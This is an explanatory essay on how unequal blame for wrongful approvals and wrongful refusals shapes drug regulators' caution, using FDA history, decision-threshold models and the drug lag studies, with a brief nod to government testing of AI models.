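# How unequal blame for errors and career incentives shape safety inspectors, from drug approval to government AI testing

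## What safety regulators decide and the two ways they can be wrong

Safety regulators are public officials who decide whether a medicine, aircraft, pesticide or other product is safe enough for people to use. Because their evidence is incomplete, they sometimes let a harmful product reach the public or keep a useful one from it. Harmful products tend to have identifiable victims, and an inquiry often follows. When a useful product never arrives, people stay ill or die without learning that something could have helped them. Since at least the 1970s, economists and political scientists have asked whether officials make worse decisions for the public when they are blamed for only one of these errors. Most of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. But the question applies wherever a government checks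 products for danger, including at the government institutes that now test advanced AI models.

### False approval, false refusal and delay

A false approval lets a harmful or useless product through. Even a useless drug can hurt patients, who bear its side effects without any benefit. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is an example. Doctors prescribed it widely in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage, although no controlled trial had shown that it worked. When researchers did run such trials, it failed. In 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst showed that the daughters of women who had taken it had a markedly higher rate of vaginal cancer. Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, argued in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974) that hardly anyone could have foreseen a cancer that would appear 15 to 20 years later in the patient's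 child. But a trial would have shown that the drug had no benefit to justify any risk.

An official can judge the evidence well, still make a false approval, and face the hearings and the headlines. Trials enrol limited numbers of patients, and the economist Henry Grabowski pointed out in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that rare or slow side effects may appear only after many people have taken a drug. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine as an example in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute where he was a fellow. The vaccine protected against the virus, but it also caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people, a side effect unknown when the agency approved it.

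A false refusal rejects a product whose benefits exceed its harms. It is the harder error to detect, because a refused drug stops producing evidence, at least in the country that refused it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an undated essay by critics of the agency, argues that a bad drug on the market causes injuries and complaints that lead to a medical review, so the error tends to be corrected, while keeping a good drug off the market has no visible result. A refusal can also be right for the average patient but wrong for others. The pharmacologist William Wardell, quoted in the foreword to Grabowski's book, observed that a drug that is less effective and more toxic than existing treatment "on average" may still be the best one for some patients.

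Delay cost is the benefit lost while a product that the regulator will eventually approve waits for its decision. US law gave the FDA 180 days to rule on a new drug. Congress thought this limit a fair balance between time to evaluate and prompt marketing, according to what was then its General Accounting Office (GAO). The agency often took much longer. Among drugs submitted in 1975 that the FDA itself classed as important, GAO found some that had taken between 12 and 32 months, half of them over 20. Dobutamine, a treatment for heart failure, took 31. Some of this waiting produces information that prevents false approvals, so not all of it is wasted. But patients go without the drug in the meantime even when the final decision is correct, so delay needs a separate name from wrong decisions.

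Much of the literature calls the two wrong verdicts "Type I" and "Type II" errors, but writers disagree about which is which, so the plain names are clearer. Miller says a type 1 error occurs when "a harmful product is approved for marketing". The economist Walter Williams (2018), making the same complaint about the same agency in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, defines it as "the rejection or delayed approval of a drug that is safe and effective". In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true, so the label depends on whether the writer starts by supposing that the drug is bad or good.

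### Gatekeepers, inspectors and testers

What an official can get wrong also depends on the job, and discussions of regulators often run three jobs together.

Gatekeepers, such as the FDA's drug reviewers, must approve a product before anyone may sell it. Inaction therefore has the same effect as refusal, and the harm from delay builds up without anyone having decided anything.

An inspector looks for violations in something already operating or on sale, such as a factory, a mine or a drug. Here inaction has the opposite effect, because the activity continues. The inspector may cite a violation that does not exist, miss one that does, or find one and let it pass. One agency can employ people in both roles. The Heritage Foundation's *Regulatory Relief or Power Grab* describes the FDA as both a law enforcement agency and a certifier of drugs. An agency with both roles may not be equally strict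 in each. In *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, the political scientist Shep Melnick (2011) describes the agency as exacting about new drugs but lax about monitoring them once they were on sale.

A tester examines a product and reports to someone else, who decides what to do about it. Testers can overstate or understate a danger, but their mistakes affect the public only through the person who acts on the report or ignores it. This makes blame harder to assign, because the tester can say that someone else made the decision, and the decision-maker can say that the tester reported no danger.

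People in any of these jobs can also fail by checking too little, even if they reach the right verdict. At the hearings where Schmidt testified, Senator Edward Kennedy read out an internal memorandum of May 1974 about an FDA medical officer who had objected that he lacked the raw data behind some published studies. The memorandum asked him to update his summary anyway, as though he accepted the published reports as totally accurate. The verdict, right or wrong, would then have been reached without anyone checking the raw data.

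The FDA's approval of the heart drug propranolol for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, shows that a regulator can make the right decision even when its review of the evidence is poorly documented. In April 1973 a committee of outside advisers voted four to one that the drug's label should mention angina in a qualified way. The dissenter, Julia Apter, protested to her colleagues that "you got no more evidence but you got pressure from physicians", who were already prescribing the drug for that purpose. The decision belonged to Richard Crout, the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, who approved the use. When a House subcommittee asked him the next year which trials had justified it, he had no memorandum from the time to show. He searched the literature again and found 13 trials that met the agency's rules and nine more with minor flaws; 20 of those 22 found a benefit. The trials related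 to short-term use, typically two to four weeks, while the new label covered long-term treatment, and Crout conceded that the approval rested partly on extrapolation. Propranolol does relieve angina, and doctors still prescribe it.

### How the FDA became a gatekeeper

The first national drug law, passed in 1906, let the government seize adulterated or misbranded drugs and prosecute their makers, but, as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, it gave no agency the power to clear a drug before sale. In 1937, a company sold an untested liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to file an application showing that a new drug was safe. The application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time, so a reviewer could not delay a drug simply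 by doing nothing.

The bill had been stuck in Congress until the FDA used the deaths to get it moving. Most of the victims were African-American men taking the drug for venereal disease, but according to Melnick, the agency drew attention to the death of a photogenic young white girl from Oklahoma. This matters for any argument that rests on "visible" victims, because their visibility depends partly on who has a reason to publicize them.

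Thalidomide came next. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, women in Europe who had taken this tranquilliser during pregnancy gave birth to children with severe deformities. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, would not approve it. She held out, Ferg and Morrow write in *The Crystallization of American Drug Law*, "under intense industry pressure". When the story broke, she became an international celebrity. Her fame would encourage other reviewers to withhold approval, but her case also shows that a reviewer who does so faces complaints from the company, which knows exactly what it is losing.

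Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962, after the scandal. Grabowski lists three main changes. First, companies had to document a new drug's efficacy as well as its safety. Second, they had to submit a plan and animal test results before giving a drug to human subjects, and the FDA could stop the research. Third, they could advertise only the claims that the agency had approved in the labelling. The amendments also in effect ended automatic approval. Companies had to prove efficacy with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA also applied this standard to drugs first sold between 1938 and 1962. By 1974 it had removed more than 700 products for lack of effectiveness.

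The foreword to Grabowski's book calls this response "largely a non sequitur". The criticism has some merit, because thalidomide was a safety problem and Kelsey had stopped it with powers the agency already held. Schmidt in effect answered with the example of DES, a drug whose danger nobody saw in time but which could have been found to be ineffective. The 1962 amendments also changed less than they seem to have. According to Carpenter, as Melnick relays it, the FDA had already been weighing efficacy for years, reasoning that nobody can call a drug safe without asking what it is for, and the amendments confirmed that practice. Critics soon charged that the amendments had also sharply reduced the supply of new drugs.

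### The testimony of Schmidt and Miller

Those critics also had an explanation for the agency's behaviour. Grabowski wrote that an official faces heavy personal consequences for approving a drug that goes wrong and gains little from approving one that goes right, while outsiders bear all the harm of delay. Reviewers are immune from lawsuits, so the consequences come through congressional hearings, television and newspapers.

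Advocates of this view most often cite a remark by Schmidt as evidence. It is widely repeated without a source, but Grabowski traces it to a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October 1974. Schmidt said that he had searched the agency's whole history for a case in which Congress had investigated "the failure of FDA to approve a new drug" and had found none, whereas hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. His staff concluded that if they settled a controversy by approving the drug, an investigation would probably follow, and that if they turned it down, "no inquiry will be made".

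Schmidt was well placed to know, but he was also involved in the dispute. In August, ten serving FDA employees and one former employee had testified under subpoena at the Senate hearings. By Kennedy's summary, they said that the agency harassed them when they decided against the drug industry's interests: files went missing, superiors had memoranda changed, and managers transferred people out of their fields. Schmidt promised to investigate and asked the senators not to rely on one side's account. The foreword to Grabowski's book later dismissed the reviewers' charges as unsubstantiated. If the charges were even partly true, the agency was penalizing some reviewers for decisions against the industry while Schmidt was describing the outside penalties for approving drugs.

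Congress paid somewhat more attention to delay than Schmidt's remark suggests. Kennedy's staff had told Schmidt that the August hearing would be about "drug lag", the later arrival of new medicines in the United States than elsewhere, and Kennedy opened it by mentioning critics who thought the agency too slow. GAO, which works for Congress, examined approval times a few years later. Strictly read, Schmidt's claim is still correct, because he was talking about investigations into the refusal of a particular drug. The hearing even supports him in a way, since he brought a long prepared statement on drug lag but spent much of his appearance answering charges that the FDA was too kind to industry. That statement also contained a franker admission than his famous remark, though it is quoted far less often. According to the U.S. Senate record, he wrote that when faced with difficult decisions,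 "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety".

In the early 1980s, Miller led the FDA team reviewing human insulin made by gene-splicing, the first medicine produced that way. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application arrived, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but still refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". By this account, he was worried about appearing hasty, and more evidence about insulin could not have removed that worry.

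The ending gets less attention. When the supervisor went on holiday, Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* quotes the anecdote only as far as the refusal and treats it as typical of the agency. In the full story, one official put protecting himself from blame first, but a more senior official, who was presumably more exposed to it, did not. Miller does not say how much delay the refusal caused. We also have only his word for the conversation, which he published well after the event to support a proposal for reform.

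Under that proposal, private certifying bodies would oversee trials and do the first review of applications, paid by the drug companies and competing for their business. Most of the others who repeat the claim also want looser rules. Williams, who calls Schmidt's remark strong evidence of overcaution, argues for near-automatic US approval of drugs already cleared in places such as Canada and the European Union. The foreword to Grabowski's book compares drug companies to farmers feeding the public and proposes dropping the efficacy requirement. Grabowski is more guarded and begins with modest changes, such as outside advisers and a route of appeal. These writers had reason to pick stories that suited them, though that does not make the testimony false. Schmidt did not share their conclusion. Ten weeks before his speech, he had told the Senate that the drug laws struck a proper balance between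 protecting patients and encouraging new drugs, and that critics who wanted to weaken the efficacy requirement were "fundamentally misguided".

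## How unequal blame shifts the point at which a regulator approves

A short calculation turns Schmidt's complaint into a prediction about which products an agency will approve. Suppose an official puts the probability that a product is harmful at p. If she approves it and it is harmful, the public loses an amount H. If she refuses it and it was sound, the public loses B, the benefit that people would have had from it. Correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then carries an expected loss of p × H, and refusal an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The public does better with approval whenever

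p < B / (B + H)

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which a regulator will still approve. If a false approval does four times as much damage as a false refusal, so that B = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is 0.20. The public would then want the agency to approve a product with a 15 per cent chance of being harmful and refuse one with a 25 per cent chance.

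Medicine has a version of the same rule. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing the "treatment threshold", the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. According to *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, a doctor should treat almost everyone if the treatment's benefit is much larger than its harm. If the two are equal, she should treat when disease is at least as likely as not, and if the harm is much larger, she should wait until she is practically certain the patient has the disease.

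The official's own losses are another matter. Her blame weights, a for a false approval and r for a false refusal, are the shares of each error's social cost that fall on her through criticism, investigation or career damage. She compares p × a × H with (1 − p) × r × B, and approves when

p < rB / (rB + aH)

With B still 1 and H still 4, suppose the official bears nine-tenths of the loss from a false approval but only a tenth of the loss from a false refusal. Her threshold falls to 0.1/3.7, or about 0.03. For a product with a 10 per cent chance of harm, the public's expected loss is 0.4 from approval and 0.9 from refusal. Her own expected loss is 0.36 from approval and 0.09 from refusal, so she refuses. If the weights are swapped, the threshold rises to 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. An official with those weights would approve a product with a 50 per cent chance of harm, even though the public's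 expected loss is 2 from approval and only 0.5 from refusal.

Unequal blame can therefore make an official too lax as easily as too cautious, depending only on the ratio of a to r. The public's threshold of 0.20 is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and the ratio divides those odds, so a ratio of nine makes them 1 to 36. An official who bore one per cent of both costs would approve exactly what the public wants, although she would have little reason to study the file. The damage also depends on which products are submitted. If every product were plainly safe or plainly dangerous, few would fall between the public's threshold and the official's, and even a very biased official would still make the right decisions.

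### Where the weights come from

*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) gives a weight of 1 to a life that a drug saves and a weight of w, which corresponds to a/r, to a life that it takes. At w = 1.5, a patient would be barely willing to accept a drug with a 15 per cent chance of saving him and a 10 per cent chance of killing him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set w at 1. Zeckhauser recalls that when his wife had stage 3 breast cancer, her doctors said that a bone marrow transplant killed 4 per cent of patients and that they did not like doing such procedures. They were reluctant to say how much it would improve her chances, and guessed 10 per cent when pressed. She had the transplant and recovered.

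They suspect that the FDA also departs from a plain comparison of lives by setting a ceiling on risk and a separate floor on efficacy. A drug that killed some patients could then fail the risk test no matter how many more it saved. This picture is simplified, and they concede that outsiders cannot readily observe how the agency weighs risk against efficacy.

The weight given to an error may come from the decision-maker's own conscience. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) propose asking a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much she would regret withholding a necessary treatment and how much she would regret giving an unnecessary one. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 should treat once the probability of disease reaches one third. Tsalatsanis and colleagues regard her regret as a preference that should inform the decision. Relying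 on regret is more troubling when the decision-maker is a public official, because she may feel it only for the victims she can picture.

Most of the literature on officials, though, attributes their bias to political oversight. Legislators cannot check an agency's technical work, so they rely on signals from the media, interest groups and constituents, which political scientists call "fire alarms". *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) shows how an uneven flow of these signals leads to uneven political control, which biases the agency's decisions. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that if the overseer has simple tools and coarse signals but the field is complicated, an agency will treat similar cases differently as well as favor one side.

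Writers on drug regulation usually assume that wrongly approving a drug draws more complaints than wrongly rejecting one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats the point in almost the same terms Grabowski used in 1976. In other fields, wrongful rejections may draw more complaints. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which concerns officials who decide with the help of software, observes that an official who expects many complaints about negative decisions has a reason to approve too often.

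Caution can arise even without blame. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) models an adviser who recommends either a safe course or a risky one, and future employers judge her ability by the result. Employers learn nothing about her from safe advice, so her reputation stays the same. Risky advice can raise or lower it, and an adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend the risk ends up with a better reputation, on average, if she recommends the safe course instead. As a result, some worthwhile risks go unrecommended. The effect disappears when the evidence is conclusive, because employers then learn nothing about the adviser from her recommendation.

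### A regulator who can wait

The threshold formula describes a single yes-or-no choice. A drug reviewer can usually also hold the file and ask for more data. The standard treatment of that option is *Protection without Capture* (2004), a mathematical model by Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist whose history of the FDA Melnick reviewed.

In Carpenter's model, the agency tries to learn how dangerous a drug is, meaning how many people it would harm in a given period. Each trial result adds a little information and a lot of noise, so the agency's estimate fluctuates at first and settles towards the true value as results accumulate. The model treats approval as final. The FDA can have a drug recalled, but Carpenter assumes that a recall would not restore the agency's reputation, because everyone would take it as proof of a bad decision. The agency approves drugs because approval brings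 a political payoff, A. Without this payoff, it would protect itself best by never approving anything. The payoff is larger when the disease is common, when patients and their allies are well organized, and when no other treatment exists.

The best policy for such an agency is to set a threshold and approve a drug when its estimate of the drug's danger falls to that level. With complete knowledge, the agency would set the threshold where the drug's continuing damage to its reputation equals the benefit of approval spread over time. Carpenter writes this as δA, where A is the benefit of approval and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. If A is 50 and δ is 10 per cent a year, the agency would approve a fully understood drug if the damage to its reputation were less than 5 a year. Early in a review, the threshold is well below 5, because a promising estimate may still be luck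 and another month of data could reveal the mistake. As data accumulate, the agency has less left to learn, and the threshold rises towards δA.

In the model, very quick approvals are rare. Some drugs are never approved, even though the agency cannot reject them, because their estimates never fall to the approval threshold. Carpenter notes that this resembles the FDA's practice of calling a drug "not approvable" and leaving the company free to send more data. Increasing A shortens the wait, so organized patients get their drugs sooner. The agency in the model is risk-neutral and waits because it learns more by waiting, so slow approval alone does not show that reviewers are timid.

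The model was meant mainly to explain why large, old firms get faster approvals than small, new ones. The usual explanation was capture, the theory that established companies get a regulator to serve their interests. Its best-known proponent, the economist George Stigler, advised scholars to infer the real purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter shows that this inference can be wrong. If firms differ in how safe their products tend to be, and the agency learns about each firm from its earlier applications, it starts reviewing a familiar firm's drug with less uncertainty. It therefore has less to gain by waiting and approves sooner. Large firms become familiar because they submit more drugs. Given identical trial data, even a firm with a somewhat below-average safety reputation can win approval faster than a firm the agency has never dealt with. This holds only if the reputation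 is not too bad and the approval comes fairly early, because a long review makes up for the agency's ignorance of the newcomer.

Firms also gain by being first to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying once they have a drug that works tolerably well. Imagine 1,000 patients and a series of drugs, each of which helps half of those who take it. The first drug satisfies 500 people, the second satisfies 250 of those who remain, and the third satisfies 125. Political demand drops most sharply between the first drug and the second, so the second waits longer for approval. A later drug can wait longer even when it is moderately better, though one that cured nine patients in ten would have a shorter wait than an earlier one that cured one in ten. To support the assumption about lobbying, Carpenter cites AIDS activists, who put heavy pressure on the FDA while it was reviewing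 the drug ddI but took their protest against high prices to the New York Stock Exchange. Large companies tend to reach new markets first, so this advantage also goes mostly to them.

None of these firms has influence over the agency. To distinguish the model from regulatory capture, Carpenter proposes checking whether the advantage of size shrinks after controlling for the number of earlier applications, and whether the advantage of being first depends on how well patients are organized or on how well producers are. The paper does not run those tests. It cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson, who found shorter approval times between 1990 and 1992 for firms with more employees, more research and more applications. That fits the model, but Olson's interpretation was that the agency used a firm's size and experience as clues to the quality of its drugs.

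### Which products firms submit

The agency in Carpenter's model reviews whatever companies submit. In practice, companies choose what to submit and when, with the regulator's likely decision in mind. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) included that choice in a second model and tested it on the FDA.

A firm has a product that is either fairly good or slightly worse. The firm knows which, but the regulator knows only the odds. The firm can run up to two trials with public results, and at every stage it may submit the product, test again or give up. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does. Its standard is met by the good product after one success and by the worse one only after two. When a product arrives with a single success, the regulator often cannot tell which kind it is. If it approved all such products, firms with the worse product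 would submit as soon as they had one success. So it approves only some, at a rate that leaves a firm with the worse product no better off submitting than testing again or giving up. However careful the regulator is, it will then approve some products that fall short of its standard and refuse some that meet it.

A firm's alternative to submitting a product depends on how long testing has gone on. After one successful trial, the alternative is to run another. Trials are expensive for small firms, so a small firm with a weak product is strongly tempted to submit at once, and the regulator has to refuse often to discourage this. Large firms can test more cheaply, so the regulator can approve their early submissions more freely. Among quickly tested products, false approvals should therefore be more common for large firms. If a product failed its first trial and succeeded in its second, the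 alternative was to give up after the failure. A small firm shows some confidence in its product by paying for an expensive second trial, so the regulator approves such products more readily, and false approvals become more common for small firms. False refusals follow the opposite pattern in both cases, because the regulator refuses less when it approves more.

To measure false approval for the test, Carpenter and Ting used a 1990 GAO report that checked whether drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 later proved to have serious risks. For 196 of those drugs, they counted the lines of text describing significant changes to the label. Half had none, and the longest entry ran to 48 lines. In a second set of 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, they counted a drug as a false approval if at least one other highly developed country later took it off the market, which happened to 6.1 per cent.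 They measured a firm's size and experience by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human trials, and split the drugs by firm size and length of testing. The model predicts that experience has an effect only among the larger firms.

| Group of drugs | Predicted effect of more experience on false approvals | Label changes | Withdrawals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger firms, short testing | More | More when testing took under 72 months; no clear effect under 96 | No clear effect |
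| Larger firms, long testing | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Smaller firms | None | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The evidence is stronger for the less intuitive half of the reversal, that experienced firms get fewer bad drugs through after long testing. Among larger firms' long-tested drugs, the rate of foreign withdrawal was 9 percentage points lower with a typical step up in experience, a drop nearly as large as the group's whole rate. The corresponding effect on labels was tiny, at most about half a line. The evidence for the other half, that experienced firms get more bad drugs through after short testing, rests on 18 drugs, and it faded when Carpenter and Ting widened the group to 34.

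In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm shows confidence in its product by submitting a costly application, so cheaper applications should lead to fewer approvals and fewer false approvals. In 1992 Congress introduced fees from drug companies to pay for faster review. Carpenter and Ting treat this change as a net saving for applicants because the value of earlier sales far exceeded the fee. Shorter expected reviews were associated with fewer false approvals, but the relationship was statistically clear only when false approvals were measured as drugs that never entered five or more advanced markets. Companies themselves may have decided to stay out of those markets. Better methods of detecting hazards, which arrived in the same years, could also explain the result.

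All these measures are rough. A label change may reflect good monitoring after a reasonable approval. The data contain only approved drugs, so they cannot test the predictions about false refusals. A more important limitation for the argument about blame, given in a footnote, is that the model counts errors against the regulator's own standard, so an agency could score well even if fear of hearings had made it far stricter than the public wanted. The reversal is still a reason not to judge an agency's character by counting its bad approvals, because the count can rise or fall with the mix of firms and the length of their trials while the officials' motives stay the same.

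### Caution that serves the public

The official with blame weights of 0.9 and 0.1 stops approving when the chance of harm reaches 2.7 per cent. An unbiased official would do the same if they believed that a false approval does 36 times as much damage as a false refusal. Nobody could tell the two apart from their decisions alone. Anyone who accuses an official of overcaution therefore needs a view of where the public's own threshold lies, and it might be low for several good reasons.

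An unbiased regulator may still set a strict threshold because the possible harm is large. If a harmful product would do 99 units of harm and a safe one would bring 1 unit of benefit (H = 99, B = 1), the regulator would refuse anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. Criminal courts also accept far more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* treats a ten-to-one imbalance between the two as society's preference.

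The value of learning also lowers the threshold for immediate approval. Suppose again that B = 1 and H = 4, and that one more trial would settle whether a product is harmful, at a delay cost of 0.2. Approving at once beats waiting only if p × 4 is less than 0.2, that is, if p is below 0.05. The option to run the trial has cut the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05, although nobody has behaved badly. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses the general case, in which a decision-maker can adopt a policy, reject it or gather more evidence at a cost, and may put extra weight on the error of adopting a harmful policy. Unequal blame lowers the threshold further. If the official bears nine-tenths of the harm but only a tenth of the delay cost, she will approve at once only when p is below about 0.006.

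Waiting is most valuable when a mistake is permanent. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a new technology both by using it, which is risky because use is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays benefits people want sooner. The paper recommends limiting the pace of adoption and adjusting the limit as learning proceeds. It judges the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in large AI experiments to have been premature in hindsight, but defends speed limits as a principled form of regulation.

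The argument weakens, and may even reverse, where a regulator can withdraw a product. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out the public's best policy when learning continues after release. That policy has separate cut-offs for abandoning tests, releasing the product and withdrawing it if later evidence is unfavourable. In practice, firms run the tests, and a firm may give up on a product whose benefits go mostly to other people. If those benefits are large, the regulator should lower its approval standard to keep the firm testing, but if they are small and approval rules are its only tool, raising the standard can be right.

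Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further and argue that uncertainty about a drug can be a reason to allow it. They compare two treatments over two periods. One is known to work half the time. The other also works half the time on average, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. A patient who starts with the uncertain treatment, stays with it if it works and switches if it fails can expect 1.085 healthy periods, against 1 for a patient who takes the known treatment in both periods. The gain multiplies over many patients and years. The argument depends on someone noticing the failures and acting on them, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that agencies hesitate to reverse their decisions.

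Strictness may also produce better evidence. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, extend the Carpenter and Ting model to the product's users. A regulator with a higher standard than the firm's makes the firm test more than it otherwise would. Users then know more, so they buy with greater confidence and switch more readily to better products. Laurence Tai's *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* applies similar reasoning to politicians. An agency whose preferences differ from theirs can sometimes get better information from a company than the politicians could, which would give them a reason to delegate the decision. On either account, an agency that looks too strict about one drug may be helping to maintain the quality of evidence about all drugs.

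### Evidence that would separate the two

The most direct test of whether an agency is too strict or too lax is to look at products close to its threshold for approval. If that threshold matches the public's, benefits and harms should be roughly equal for the riskiest product it approves and for the most promising one it refuses. Large net benefits among products that it barely approved, or that it refused but other countries accepted, would suggest that it is too strict, and large net harms would suggest that it is too lax. Averages over all approved products are much less informative, because most of those products were never in doubt. A low rate of later withdrawals could mean that the FDA is too strict, but it could also mean that companies submitted few dangerous drugs, or that the agency was slow to withdraw those it had approved. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore go too far in suggesting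 that if hardly any approved drugs are withdrawn, the FDA is almost certainly too strict. Attempts to calculate the best standard of proof for drug trials address the same question by assigning values to H and B.

Changes in outside scrutiny provide a second kind of evidence. Press coverage, a hearing or a new patients' group can change how much blame an error brings without changing the harm it does. If approvals shift while the medical stakes stay the same, blame is the more likely cause. Scandals are imperfect tests because they often bring new information about danger as well as more scrutiny.

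Officials and the public differ more sharply over uncertainty. To the public, a drug that the agency can quickly withdraw is a smaller risk than one whose damage is permanent. To an official who fears for her reputation, the two may seem equally risky, since a withdrawal makes her mistake public. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that she would also do better with a known risk than with an uncertain one of the same average size, whereas their argument about learning favours the uncertain one. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two equally effective drugs. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The new one had a best estimate of one death in 150,000, though some scientists put it at zero and others as high as one in 50,000. Fifty-seven per cent chose the old drug, mostly because they thought a death from the new one would be harder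 to defend in court. The judges were not regulators, but most accepted more expected deaths in exchange for a decision that was easier to defend, as the blame model predicts.

It is hard to tell from officials' stated reasons whether fear of blame makes them cautious. In the early 1980s, Viscusi and Zeckhauser trained FDA staff in decision analysis and asked why they resisted acting on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common reply was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. That could equally reflect a fear of blame or a sound belief that some drugs do enormous and permanent harm. It is more useful to ask what an official expects to learn by waiting. A delay may be justified if it brings in new trial results, but the supervisor in Miller's insulin story was not waiting for any.

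## What the drug lag studies measured

The first economists to measure the effects of the FDA's caution counted drugs. In 1973 the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman asked how many more new drugs American patients would have had without the 1962 law, and what those drugs would have been worth to them. Other researchers compared the United States with Britain or tried to count deaths. These studies show that the rules had drawbacks, but they provide much less evidence about whether officials' fear of blame contributed to them.

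### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, he assumed that companies introduce new drugs in response to demand, after a delay, and measured demand by such things as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to the years 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast later years, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports the estimated effect as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. American introductions also fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones.

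Congress had meant the law to keep useless drugs out, and losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if they were all useless. Peltzman tested this possibility with consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for a product and what they did pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a drug that costs $4 gains $6. If she finds it is worth only $3 to her, she has lost $1 and stops buying it. Demand for drugs sold on false promises should therefore fall as patients gain experience with them. Peltzman used prices and market shares to compare demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman found little difference before 1962 and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. Hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association classed fewer than one new drug in ten as ineffective,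 both before and after the law, which suggested the same.

He estimated that avoiding ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year. He also estimated that $300 million to $400 million was lost because fewer drugs arrived and companies could say less about them, and another $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. His figures for safety were more speculative. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) reports them as a further $200 million lost through delays to especially effective drugs and less than $50 million saved by avoiding injuries.

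The forecast used only demand, so the shortfall included the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies as well as Congress. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Gieringer points out that the slowdown also began some months before the amendments took effect. Other countries had a slowdown too.

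The valuation depends on doctors finding out which drugs work. Seidman observes that doctors choose drugs but neither pay for them nor take them, and can seldom learn much from their own patients without a large controlled experiment. Demand for a drug may therefore be steady after four years because the drug works or because nobody has noticed that it doesn't. Doctors prescribed DES for years although it did not work, so it could have passed Peltzman's test.

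McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, disputed Peltzman's method in the journal that had published his study, and he replied. In a 1972 dissertation, James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion from Peltzman's, finding that the benefits of the efficacy rule exceeded the cost of the extra tests, but Gieringer objects that he left out the losses from delay. A staff economist for a government review panel thought the evidence was too weak for any firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers.

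A later reply, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, argues that in an unregulated market, cheap and poor trials would drive out expensive and good ones. Buyers can't tell whether a drug is safe and effective without good trials. If the reply is right, Peltzman's method undervalues the law, because it counts the benefit of keeping bad drugs out but omits the benefit of better evidence about all the others. The reply also accepts that a regulator can demand too much and make research too expensive.

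### Britain as a comparison

At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. He did mention two beta blockers, the heart drugs practolol and oxprenolol, which he had found in unpublished work by William Wardell.

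Wardell, a pharmacologist, sorted the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 into those available only in the United States, only in Britain, or in both, and found that the United States was well behind. After reviewing the medical evidence, he concluded that most of the drugs he examined should have been on sale in America. British doctors told him that they considered these drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. Wardell also judged that new drugs had caused few extra injuries in Britain.

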